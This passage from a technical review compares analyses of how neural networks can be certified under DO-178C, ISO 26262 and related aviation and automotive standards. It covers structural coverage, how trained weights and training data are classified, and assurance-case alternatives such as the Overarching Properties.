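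The Munich team's Level D verdicts come from that paper, and its Level C verdicts come from *Runway Sign Classifier*. The Daedalean column combines two reports, one by Cima and colleagues with EASA and one by Balduzzi and colleagues with the FAA. "Not required" means DO-178C omits the item at that level, and a blank means there is no verdict to compare.

| Item | Salay and Czarnecki | Wilkinson and colleagues | Munich team, Level D | Munich team, Level C | Daedalean reports | Luettig and colleagues |
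|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Subject* | *Single units under ISO 26262* | *Controller that learns in flight* | *Fixed network* | *Two fixed networks and a monitor* | *Fixed networks for camera images* | *ML in aircraft generally* |
| Planning, configuration management, quality assurance | | | Satisfiable | | Satisfiable, with added plans | |
| Complete requirements | Adaptable | Adaptable | Satisfiable | Adaptable | Adaptable | Adaptable |
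| Low-level requirements and design | Adaptable | Adaptable | Not required | Satisfiable | Adaptable | Adaptable |
| Coding standards and code review | Standards not applicable; review adaptable | Standards satisfiable; review adaptable | Not required | | Adaptable | |
| Traceability | | Adaptable | Satisfiable between levels of requirements | Unsatisfiable for the weights | | Unsatisfiable below the data |
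| Requirements-based testing | Adaptable | Adaptable | Satisfiable | Satisfiable for the model | Adaptable | Adaptable |
| Structural coverage | Adaptable | Unsatisfiable | Not required | Satisfiable as written, unsatisfiable in purpose | Adaptable | Unsatisfiable |
| Tool qualification | | | | Satisfiable by checking outputs | Unsatisfiable for training tools | Adaptable |
| Target hardware | Satisfiable | Adaptable | Satisfiable | | Unsatisfiable for graphics processors | Satisfiable on existing avionics computers |

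### The common pattern

The objectives for planning, configuration management and quality assurance still apply to machine learning because they concern records and responsibilities, whatever the files contain. The Munich team considered these objectives achievable at every level, not only at Level D. Its main difficulty was that Git, the usual system for tracking versions of code, can slow down when it tracks many image files, so the team kept the images on a separate server and let Git track a small text file that refers to them.

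These objectives can still become expensive to meet. Luettig and colleagues note that any update to certified software triggers a new certification, but developers of ML models want to update them regularly. Developers can often show that a small change to an ordinary program leaves most of it unaffected, but they can't count on this when they retrain a model. Salay and colleagues point out that retraining, even on the same data, can produce a model with a very different structure, which makes it difficult to reuse parts of an earlier safety assessment.

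The unfavourable verdicts mostly concern coding standards, code review, traceability and structural coverage. To satisfy these objectives in substance, someone has to examine a piece of the implementation and explain its purpose. Wilkinson and colleagues, however, found no special difficulty with coding standards, presumably because people still write the code of a learning algorithm, though not the values it learns.

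Most analysts rewrite the objectives on requirements to focus on data. Vidot and colleagues give the example of a runway, whose appearance under all weather, light and sensor conditions nobody can fully describe in text or in a formal model. Developers collect images instead, but they then have to describe the operating conditions thoroughly and show that the images represent them, so the specification problem moves to the data and remains unsolved.

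### Differences that come from assumptions

Much of the variation within each row disappears when the analyses use the same assumptions. Wilkinson and colleagues' verdicts on testing and the target computer are based on a controller whose learned state changes in flight. Fixed weights would make both items easier to satisfy, but the verdict on structural coverage would stay the same because the purpose of the weights would be no clearer.

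The safety level matters much more under DO-178C than under ISO 26262. DO-178C drops most of its design and code objectives at Level D, whereas ISO 26262 keeps the same tables of methods at every ASIL and changes how strongly it recommends each method. Salay and Czarnecki's scores therefore hardly varied from ASIL A to ASIL D, and a car maker cannot use a low ASIL to avoid the difficult items the way the Munich team used Level D.

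The verdicts on hardware depend mostly on the chip and where it sits. Luettig and colleagues distinguish three arrangements:

- The model runs on an existing avionics computer. The hardware needs no new certification, but computing power and memory are limited.
- An ML chip sits inside a computer that several aircraft functions share. It must meet the highest level the computer serves, typically Level A.
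- An ML chip sits in a separate box. It needs only the level of the function that uses it, and the main computer can block faulty outputs.

The Stuttgart LED detector fits the first arrangement, while Daedalean's traffic detector needs far more computing power than such a computer provides. The two analyses therefore reach opposite verdicts on hardware without contradicting each other. Salay and Czarnecki's favourable verdict is narrower, because it concerns whether the test environment resembles the target, not whether the chip itself is safe.

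### Structural coverage and the evidence on neurons

The analyses disagree about whether structural coverage of neurons can reveal what coverage of code reveals in an ordinary program, and differences in their assumptions do not explain the disagreement. Salay and Czarnecki thought that neuron-based measures could achieve the purpose of structural coverage, while Luettig and colleagues consider suitable measures an open question. The Munich team's view that developers can easily achieve the objective as written is compatible with either position, because the team also found that achieving it shows little about a network.

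Engineers can already measure neuron coverage. In *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022) provide DNNCov, a tool that calculates six coverage measures, including an adapted form of MC/DC. They applied the measures to image classifiers and to TaxiNet, a network for autonomous taxiing.

Interpreting the numbers is harder. Pei and colleagues ran all 10,000 test images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, through three networks, covering 57.7, 76.4 and 83.6 percent of the neurons. DO-178C requires developers to resolve such gaps, but nobody can tell from reading an inactive neuron, as a programmer can from an unexecuted line of code, whether it indicates a missing test or an unwanted function.

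Adapting MC/DC creates the same difficulty on a larger scale. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* describes one version, which applies to pairs of neurons in neighbouring layers. A test covers a pair if it shows that changing the sign of one neuron independently changes the sign of the other. Two layers of 1,000 neurons each contain a million pairs, and no requirement states which of these effects the network should have.

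#### A measure that can fall as testing increases

In 2023 Yuan and colleagues proposed Neural Coverage (NLC), which avoids the arbitrary thresholds of earlier measures. It adds up how much each layer's neuron outputs vary, individually and together. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that NLC lacks basic properties of a coverage measure.

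Suppose two tests produce outputs of 10 and −10 from one neuron. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is 100. If testers add two tests with outputs of 5 and −5, the variance falls to 62.5, so the larger test set scores lower even though it includes both original tests.

Yuan and colleagues proposed updating the NLC score only when it increases, which makes the result depend on the order of the tests. If outputs of 5 and −5 come before 10 and −10, the score rises to 25 and then to 62.5. If 10 and −10 come first, it reaches 100 and stays there. Kim and colleagues found in experiments that the order could reduce NLC by up to 10.42 percent. NLC also has no maximum, so a standard could not use it to specify when testing is complete.

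#### Whether coverage finds faults

Researchers have doubted the connection between coverage and faults since at least 2019, when *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* appeared. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) cites preliminary experiments in which coverage did not correlate significantly with either a network's performance or its robustness to adversarial attacks.

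The newest results, from language models, are similar. Ren and colleagues found that coverage reflected the variety of test inputs in 26 of 33 configurations and their balance across categories in 30. But coverage differed negligibly between error-causing inputs and noise, which suggests that it was responding to novelty. When Ren and colleagues used coverage of individual neurons to guide test generation, they obtained only 4.56 percent more adversarial inputs. They concluded that current measures can help assess simple diversity but are largely a "placebo" for finding adversarial errors.

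Kim and colleagues dispute the assumption behind much of this evidence, that a test set that exposes more faults should have higher coverage. In ordinary software, one test that exposes a bug usually covers less code than a large set of tests that all pass. Similarly, a set consisting only of adversarial images may find many errors while leaving normal behaviour untested. The negative correlation in the 2020 experiment with an MC/DC-inspired measure is therefore weaker evidence against neuron coverage than it appears.

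DO-178C uses structural coverage to find behaviour that the requirements-based tests never reached. Correlations between neuron coverage and adversarial errors cannot show whether neuron coverage would do the same for a network, but this limitation does not establish that it works. A more relevant experiment would train a network with a hidden function, such as ignoring any aircraft with a particular logo, and then run ordinary tests. Neuron coverage would be useful if the gaps it reported led developers to the hidden function.

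*Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* points out that tests can reach high neuron coverage without revealing gaps in the training data, and a better measure would not fix this. High coverage means that the tests exercised many of the features the network learned from that data. If the training images contain no wheelchair users, the network may never learn a feature that represents them, and a test set that also omits them could still activate every neuron.

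#### Covering the inputs instead

For some networks, developers can avoid the problem by testing every possible input. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) compares a network with lookup tables that define the right output for each point on a grid of inputs, and stores every deviation. The comparison covers the whole grid, so it needs no statistical argument about untested inputs. According to the paper, this meets the coverage requirements of DO-178C-style methods and several of EASA's objectives on generalisation and verification.

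Testing every combination of inputs suits functions with few inputs and a complete specification. Four inputs with 100 possible values each give 100 million combinations, which a computer checking a million a second could finish in under two minutes. A colour image of 128 by 128 pixels consists of 49,152 numbers, each with 256 possible values, so the number of possible images has more than 118,000 digits. Developers also have no table of the correct output for each possible image.

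Structural coverage can be replaced for a small network that reproduces a known table. For a network that interprets camera images, the evidence supports the view that the purpose of structural coverage cannot be met, and Salay and Czarnecki's more hopeful 2018 verdict still lacks support.

### Weights as design, code or data

DO-178C can place very different demands on the same file of weights, depending on how the developer classifies it. The Munich team's *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* treats the trained network as low-level requirements, but says it may need additional written requirements, for instance for a library of matrix operations.

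Under this classification, the developer does not have to examine the weights at Level D, but Level C adds the traceability and coverage objectives that the team could not meet directly.

Luettig and colleagues instead store the weights as a parameter data item. This has precedent, since aviation has long used databases and configuration files, as Vidot and colleagues note. But all the behaviour that results from such a file must be verified even at Level D, so classifying the weights as data is more demanding at that level than classifying them as design.

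An engineer can check a configuration table of speed limits entry by entry, because each entry has a correct value. A tiny network with 10 inputs, 20 neurons in a middle layer and 4 outputs has 304 weights and biases, none of which has a correct value on its own, so the engineer can check only what they do together. Checking their combined behavior may be feasible for a network with a few numerical inputs, but not for one that interprets images.

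Treating the weights as code leads to the least favourable verdict. Vidot and colleagues conclude that if every line must serve a requirement, developers cannot use traceability to show that a trained model's implementation is complete.

The draft standard ED-324 avoids all three classifications by having developers justify the trained model as a whole. Regulators could end much of the dispute by accepting this approach, because the choice of classification is a convention. Until they do, developers have an incentive to choose whichever classification requires them to meet the fewest objectives.

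#### The status of the training data

Analysts also disagree about how to classify the training data. *Runway Sign Classifier* treats data sets as high-level requirements because they directly define the system's behaviour. Luettig et al. and Agogino et al. treat them as low-level requirements.

The difference matters most at Level D. Suppose someone labels a mandatory "do not enter" sign as an information sign. If the images count as high-level requirements, the label violates the objective that these requirements be accurate and consistent, and a reviewer should catch it. If they count as low-level requirements, no Level D objective calls for that review. Classifying the data as high-level requirements therefore gives better protection, although reviewers may be able to check only a sample of a large data set.

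How an analysis classifies the trained model also explains a contradiction over back-to-back tests, which compare a design model with the code made from it. Salay and Czarnecki judged this method not applicable to ML components, but Cima and colleagues and the draft ED-324 both call for a comparison between the trained model and the version on the aircraft's computer. The comparison is possible and necessary if the trained model is a design that someone must convert for other hardware, but if the trained model is the implementation, there is nothing to compare it with.

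In its Level C analysis, the Munich team used test results in place of human understanding of the design. A regulator that wanted someone to understand the design would reject that evidence, however the developer classified the weights.

### Low criticality under existing standards

The Munich team concluded that existing standards are enough for a fixed network at Level D, while the joint committee found them inadequate. The difference in level explains only part of this disagreement, because ED-324 will also apply at Level D, where it requires work on data and training that DO-178C does not, and EASA's objectives change little between Levels D and A.

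The rest of the conflict arises because "enough" can mean enough to comply with DO-178C or enough evidence about a trained model. The Munich team showed that a developer can meet every Level D objective if the regulator accepts its classification of the weights, but not that meeting them provides adequate evidence about the model. DO-178C has no objectives on representative data or independent test images, so the sign detector's developers could reuse their test set and still comply.

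EASA's regulations require systems to perform their intended function safely under all foreseeable conditions. Vidot and colleagues expect this requirement to stay the same for models trained offline, but they do not consider the current standards sufficient to show that such a model meets it. They make no exception for low-criticality functions.

The Munich team can reasonably reply that a Level D failure has only minor consequences, so dozens of additional objectives would be hard to justify for a sign reader that only assists the pilot. But describing the conditions that the data cover and adding a final test set that developers use only once would take little effort and remove much of the weakness.

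Whether Level D is adequate also matters for more critical systems, because the Munich team's Level C design consists of two Level D networks and a monitor. If the Level D evidence for each network is weak, the monitor has to compensate for unmeasured errors.

### End-to-end learning

Salay and colleagues wanted ISO 26262 to discourage end-to-end learning. The Munich team saw no need to divide a network into smaller parts, because the network's calculation is a simple sequence of arithmetic operations. The positions are compatible if the network only finds signs, while ordinary software reads the text and other systems control the aircraft. They conflict only if a single network handles everything from camera input to braking.

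The favourable assessments of ISO 26262 depend on excluding end-to-end networks. The 41 techniques for the architecture and the integrated software remain usable only because programmers write the architecture. In an end-to-end network, many of these techniques would have nothing to apply to. For example, testers could not check the interface between lane detection and path planning if neither existed as a separate component. The same problem would affect the DO-178C objective on the exchange of data and control between software parts, which the Munich team left to conventional methods.

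Separate components also help testers find the cause of a failure. A pedestrian detector's output shows when it has missed someone, but if an end-to-end network fails to brake, testers cannot tell from its output whether it missed the pedestrian or misjudged the distance.

Car makers have nevertheless moved towards end-to-end networks. In 2024, Luettig and colleagues described version 12 of Tesla's driving software as a significant step in that direction, and noted that the industry relied on millions of hours of driving and on human drivers to intervene. Such a system depends on the driver for much of its safety, so its use does not show that an end-to-end network can meet Part 6 of ISO 26262.

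A manufacturer could also keep the network and assign the safety requirements to an independent monitor. Ordinary software can reject a command that would turn the wheels too sharply at high speed. But the objection that Cima and colleagues raised about missed aircraft also applies to a monitor for missed pedestrians, unless it is acceptable for the car to brake for every obstacle.

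## Objections to clause-by-clause analysis and the alternatives

All of these verdicts depend on clause-by-clause analysis, which has weaknesses. An analyst who goes through a standard item by item may miss an item's purpose and cannot find a hazard that no item mentions. Some researchers therefore want developers to argue directly that a system is safe, either from three general properties or in a safety case they design themselves.

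### What an objective is for

A developer can comply with the wording of an objective and still defeat its purpose, for example by using one test image to get full statement coverage of a neural network. The best reply is that a careful analyst writes down each objective's purpose before judging it, as Wilkinson and colleagues did. But this only works if someone knows the purpose, and DO-178C gives few reasons for its objectives.

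Holloway, in *Towards Understanding the DO-178C / ED-12C Assurance Case*, began to reconstruct those reasons in 2012 at NASA's Langley Research Center. An assurance case is a structured argument that uses evidence to justify a claim about a system, and Holloway wanted to write out the one that DO-178C leaves implicit. The table rebuilds the Level C objective on structural coverage in this way, using its purpose of exposing unintended functions, and then applies the same argument to a neural network:

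| Part of the argument | Ordinary program | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Testing has reached any unintended functions | Testing has reached any unintended functions |
| Evidence | The tests ran every statement | The tests ran every statement |
| Reason | Code that serves no requirement may not run during these tests, so unexecuted statements help to reveal it | Does not hold, because an unintended function in the weights adds no statements |

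The network's developer has the required evidence, but it no longer supports the claim. An analyst who checks only that the evidence exists will call the objective satisfiable. Writing out why the evidence is supposed to support the claim exposes the problem.

Even for structural coverage, the committee's reasons are incomplete. Holloway found that its companion document gives no reason for accepting statement coverage at Level C beyond calling it satisfactory. At Level A, the committee wanted tests to explore all the logic but considered that impractical, so it chose MC/DC as a compromise based on experience with three aircraft programmes. An analyst can therefore tell what structural coverage is for, but not how much of some substitute would be enough at each level.

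Holloway and Graydon later extended the reconstruction to the whole of DO-178C. At Level D, for example, the claim that the high-level requirements properly refine the system requirements is supported by evidence of compliance, traceability, accuracy and consistency, with no reason given why these are enough. DO-178C does not define "accurate", so an analyst who treats training images as requirements has to decide what accuracy means for an image.

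The committee that wrote DO-178C tried to produce a full rationale for its objectives. Members broadly agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary, but they often disagreed about why, and even more about which levels each should apply to. Analysts can state the purpose of some objectives with confidence, but for others they have to choose a purpose.

### Hazards the old clauses leave out

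Reviewing existing clauses cannot reveal a danger they do not mention, such as mislabelled images. Several groups have therefore added clauses, including Salay and Czarnecki's twelve requirements and the work on data in the draft ED-324. These additions partly answer the objection, but they came from knowledge of how developers train models, which an analyst cannot get from the existing clauses.

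*Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, by Graydon and Holloway, gives an example from an earlier change in technology. A rule against most backward jumps might have prevented errors in assembly-language programs, but it does not apply to most high-level languages. Rules based on past mistakes may therefore offer little protection when developers adopt a new technique.

DO-178C also relies on an assumption that appears in none of its individual objectives. Holloway explains that software which meets its requirements is safe only if those requirements include everything necessary for safety. A separate safety process is supposed to supply these complete requirements. Nobody can supply them for a pedestrian detector, so a network could meet every written requirement and still be dangerous. Most gap analyses identified the missing specification, because so many objectives refer to requirements.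 But an analyst who rates those objectives one at a time may report several moderate difficulties when the assumption they all depend on has failed.

### Individual judgement and unequal clauses

A few researchers usually make all the ratings in a gap analysis, as at Waterloo, and the studies do not report how often independent raters would agree, though this would be easy to measure. Suppose two analysts separately sort the same 34 techniques, each putting 12 under "Ok", 8 under "Adapt" and 14 under "N/A". If they sorted at random in those proportions, they would still agree on about 35 percent. Cohen's kappa, a common measure, corrects for this, with 0 meaning no more agreement than chance and 1 meaning complete agreement. If the analysts actually agree on 27 techniques, or 79 percent, kappa is (0.79 − 0.35) / (1 − 0.35), or about 0.68.

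One defence of the existing ratings is that several teams published reasons for each verdict, so readers can check them. Another is that different teams reached unfavourable verdicts on traceability and structural coverage. But the later teams had often read the earlier studies, and the Munich and Stuttgart teams still classified the weights differently.

Counting the verdicts adds a further problem, because the items are so unequal. Holloway and Graydon divide DO-178C into a main argument, that the software performs its function safely, and a confidence argument, that the evidence for this is good enough. In their reconstruction, the 26 objectives for Level D have these roles:

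| Role | Objectives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct support for the main argument | 8 | The program complies with its high-level requirements |
| Stating that something exists | 4 | Developers have written high-level requirements |
| Support for confidence in the evidence | 14 | Every configuration item has an unambiguous label |

A network that failed only the objective on compliance with requirements would meet 25 of the 26 objectives, or 96 percent, but its developers could not justify using it. Salay and Czarnecki reduced this problem by giving highly recommended methods twice the weight of recommended ones, but doubling an item's weight still does not mark it as indispensable. Counts are more useful for showing which kinds of work need new methods than for measuring how close a component is to being safe.

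The same division makes some of the unfavourable verdicts less final. Holloway and Graydon placed the Level C objectives on low-level requirements and structural coverage in the confidence argument, and several experts on DO-178C agreed. All the differences between Levels B and A also belong there. Most of the objectives that a neural network cannot meet therefore give reasons to trust the evidence, and other evidence could in principle do the same. But nobody has measured how much confidence these objectives provide, so nobody can show that a substitute provides as much.

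### The untested link between compliance and safety

Even for ordinary software, researchers have little evidence that meeting a standard's objectives makes a system safe. In 2014 Graydon and Holloway organised a workshop on how to test whether it does. Supporters usually point to aviation's good record, as Holloway did in 2012 when he noted that nobody had attributed a fatal commercial accident to a software error. That was before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, in which flight-control software responded to faulty sensor readings by pushing the nose down.

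Graydon and Holloway were not convinced that a good safety record shows that a standard works. Developers who follow the standard may also be careful, and their care could explain the record. Serious accidents are too rare for anyone to measure the standard's effect accurately, and some assessors seem to be stricter than others. A standard that worked for older systems may work less well for more complex or autonomous ones.

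They also found that people mean different things when they say that a standard works. Each meaning has different implications for an objective that a neural network cannot meet:

| How a standard might work | Effect of losing one objective |
|---|---|
| Each objective catches some faults that others miss | More faults may reach the finished system |
| It prevents mistakes known from earlier projects | Little, if a trained model cannot contain that mistake |
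| It teaches developers good practice or keeps out incompetent ones | Little, if the team is still competent |
| It gives certifiers the power to demand a safer design | Little, if they can still refuse approval |

Under the filter theory in the top row, losing one objective can matter a great deal. If three independent checks each miss 10 percent of faults, one fault in 1,000 escapes all three, but removing one check lets one in 100 escape. Under the competence theory, the same loss might make almost no difference. Some workshop participants thought that the best teams would still build safe software without any standard.

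Gap analysts can reply that they study compliance, which regulators require whether or not it improves safety. That is a fair defence of the method, but it limits what a favourable verdict means. A verdict of "satisfiable" shows that an applicant can meet an item required for approval, but it is weaker evidence that the component will be safe.

### Overarching Properties

The Overarching Properties began as an FAA effort to reduce the objectives for software, hardware and systems to a small general set. Daw and Holloway, in *From Skepticism to Understanding*, give the history and the definitions. The three properties apply easily to the invented program that warns a pilot who flies too low or too fast:

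| Property | What the applicant must show | Warning program |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The written behaviour is a correct and complete record of what is wanted | The requirements cover both height and speed |
| Correctness | The product does what is written, under foreseeable operating conditions | The alarm sounds in both cases |
| Innocuity | Any part that the written behaviour does not require has no unacceptable impact | A leftover test mode cannot set off or block the alarm dangerously |

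The ideas behind the Overarching Properties are old, as Daw and Holloway stress, and much of the usual process remains. Applicants still need a safety assessment, an assurance level and configuration management. Under DO-178C, they negotiate the activities for meeting fixed objectives. The main change is that they must also propose the objectives and explain why meeting them would be enough.

A property of a trained model, such as robustness, involves more than one Overarching Property. The required degree of robustness is part of the requirements, so it falls under Intent. The tests that demonstrate it, and the explanation of why they are adequate, fall under Correctness. Innocuity covers the need for the system to stay safe on inputs beyond those tested. An applicant who reports only a robustness score has therefore omitted most of the argument.

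#### A battery monitor at Level D

In a project for the FAA, a team from General Electric (GE) applied the properties to a backup battery for an aircraft's flight recorder (Paul, Prince and colleagues, *Assurance of Machine Learning-Based Aerospace Systems*, 2023). The battery powers the recorder for several minutes if the normal supply fails. Two neural networks estimate the battery's health and charge to reduce unnecessary charging cycles and make maintenance less frequent.

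According to Daw and Holloway, the work on this system established Innocuity but did not fully establish Intent and Correctness, because the data were not representative enough. This result is plausible for a Level D function. If a wrong estimate can do little harm, developers may be able to show that the networks are harmless without knowing how often they will be wrong.

#### A runway system at Level A

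GE then chose a case in which wrong answers could be catastrophic. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical system that steers an aircraft towards the runway centreline after touchdown. It has cameras on the nose and both wings. Each camera feeds its own neural network through a filter that should block inputs unlike the training data. Each network estimates the aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline and its angle to the centreline. A flight management system combines the three sets of estimates and sends commands to the autopilot.

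The team wrote a general argument for each property and illustrated it with sample requirements:

| Property | Main conditions | Sample requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Requirements are correct, complete and verifiable, and the training data suit the operating conditions | Training data include all known natural variations that can affect the output |
| Correctness | Training was sound, and the model meets its requirements on separate data, both after training and on the aircraft's computer | The network computes the angle between the aircraft and the centreline |
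| Innocuity | A safety assessment identifies every way the component could contribute to unacceptable harm, and a requirement mitigates each one | The flight management system announces a failure if all three estimates disagree for 10 cycles in a row |

Innocuity was the hardest property to adapt. It concerns parts of a product that no requirement calls for, but engineers cannot always identify such parts in a neural network. Paul and colleagues therefore work from a list of the component's possible failures. The list includes wrong answers on ordinary images that the network has not seen before, although developers expect every model to give some. The network cannot detect these errors itself, so the team added the requirement on the flight management system, which can compare three estimates.

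The argument is that if every possible failure has a mitigation, no part of the component can cause unacceptable harm. This is valid only if the list of failures is complete, which the team acknowledges is hard to prove. The difficulty resembles the one with old clauses, because an argument built from a list of hazards cannot deal with a hazard that isn't on it.

The sample requirements also leave serious gaps. The requirement on the network's angle sets no limit on the error. The alarm depends on the three networks disagreeing, but their cameras all see the same runway in the same light. In tests on simulated images, the network's error measure was about 16 at night and between 2.7 and 3.7 in other conditions. If darkness misled all three networks in the same way, their estimates would agree and no alarm would sound. Without a pilot, an alarm would also be of little use unless the system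 had a safe action to take next. Paul and colleagues present the three units only as a simple illustration of how a later part of a system can catch errors.

#### Combining the properties with existing standards

Paul and colleagues propose what they call hybrid certification, in which the Overarching Properties cover the input filter and the neural network. Developers can still use DO-178C, DO-254 and ARP4754A for conventional parts, such as the cameras' image processing and the flight management system, where those standards' objectives still serve their purpose.

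The division also creates obligations between teams. The image processing must treat every image the same way during training, testing and flight, or the test results may not apply. For Innocuity, the network's developers only have to show that adequate requirements on the flight management system exist, while someone else must show, under DO-178C, that the system meets them. A weak requirement could therefore go unnoticed if each team relied on the other to question it.

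#### What the runway study leaves open

The GE team's arguments lacked sufficient evidence, partly because of how the team chose its example. It scored four candidate systems on weighted criteria, giving publishability a weight of 9, safety criticality a weight of 1, and the maturity of existing verification evidence a weight of 0. The network came from earlier research, and its data showed one simulated runway from a camera on the right wing.

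Paul and colleagues consider their approach promising but say that it needs trials on more systems. They do not yet know how to define an abnormal image precisely enough to build the filter, or how to test efficiently whether data represent complex operating conditions. They also lack a robust way to detect a network's failures in flight and a way to state its probability of failure as engineers do for a conventional sensor. These are largely the problems that the gap analyses found. A new form of argument does not supply the missing evidence, though it makes clearer where that evidence is needed.

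### Safety cases

A safety case gives developers even more freedom, because they choose the structure of the whole argument as well as the evidence. Kurd and Kelly's argument for neural networks was an early example. Some standards already require a safety case. Graydon and Holloway note that ISO 26262 prescribes some of the contents, while other standards leave more to the developer.

Daw and Holloway describe an automotive safety case for a component that learns from data. Its developers set a numerical safety target, use tests to estimate how often the component fails under the intended conditions, and monitor it in service for failures and unfamiliar situations. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose tests support a failure rate of at most 0.1 percent in the intended conditions, 2 percent of inputs fall outside those conditions, and the monitor misses 5 percent of those inputs.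 If every missed input caused a failure, this would add 0.1 percentage points (2 percent × 5 percent). The total failure rate could then be almost 0.2 percent, nearly twice what the tests alone suggest.

Such an argument can include hazards that no existing clause covers, and it shows which figure matters most and where the case is weakest. Developers can measure errors on a test set, but they may have to guess how often a car will meet conditions the test set doesn't cover.

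### Subjective judgement and unpredictable approval

Like gap analyses, both alternatives depend on someone judging whether an argument is good enough. Reviewers can check a case for missing parts, faulty structure and insufficient detail, but its strength is a matter of opinion. An argument is also meant to persuade, so a well-written case may win more confidence than its evidence deserves. Reviewers can guard against this by looking for defeaters, as in *Arguing machine learning assurance for certification* (2025), which applies the Overarching Properties to three ML systems.

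Several researchers have proposed calculating confidence in an assurance case instead of relying on opinion. According to slides by Rushby (2017), Graydon and Holloway examined 12 of these proposals and got implausible results from all of them by changing the examples in the original papers. Rushby thinks the methods fail because they treat a case as a collection of evidence and ignore its logic. Regulators therefore have no reliable formula for comparing two safety cases, and they don't have one for comparing gap analyses either.

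Approval is also harder to predict without a fixed list of objectives. The group that developed the Overarching Properties spent much of 2017 and 2018 trying to write criteria for deciding whether a product had them. Case studies showed deficiencies in that approach, and in 2019 the group published the properties without the criteria. The three arguments in *Arguing machine learning assurance for certification* share some features, but their strategies differ with the technology and its use. An applicant could therefore study an approved argument and still not know whether a similar one would be approved.

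The best reply is that existing standards are less predictable than they look. Holloway and Graydon suggest that the lack of stated reasons in DO-178C may explain why applicants report differences between assessors. Applicants can also reduce the uncertainty by agreeing on a plan with the regulator early. Paul and colleagues recommend a plan as detailed as the certification plan under DO-178C, but it would have to settle both the objectives and the activities, which takes time and expertise that a small company may not have.

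Daw and Holloway accept that checklists work well for mature technologies, where people agree on what developers must show. They recommend the Overarching Properties for technologies without such agreement. They think applicants and regulators would learn from individual cases which arguments withstand scrutiny, and could automate parts of the work once they had an accepted approach. The first applicants would bear most of the cost.
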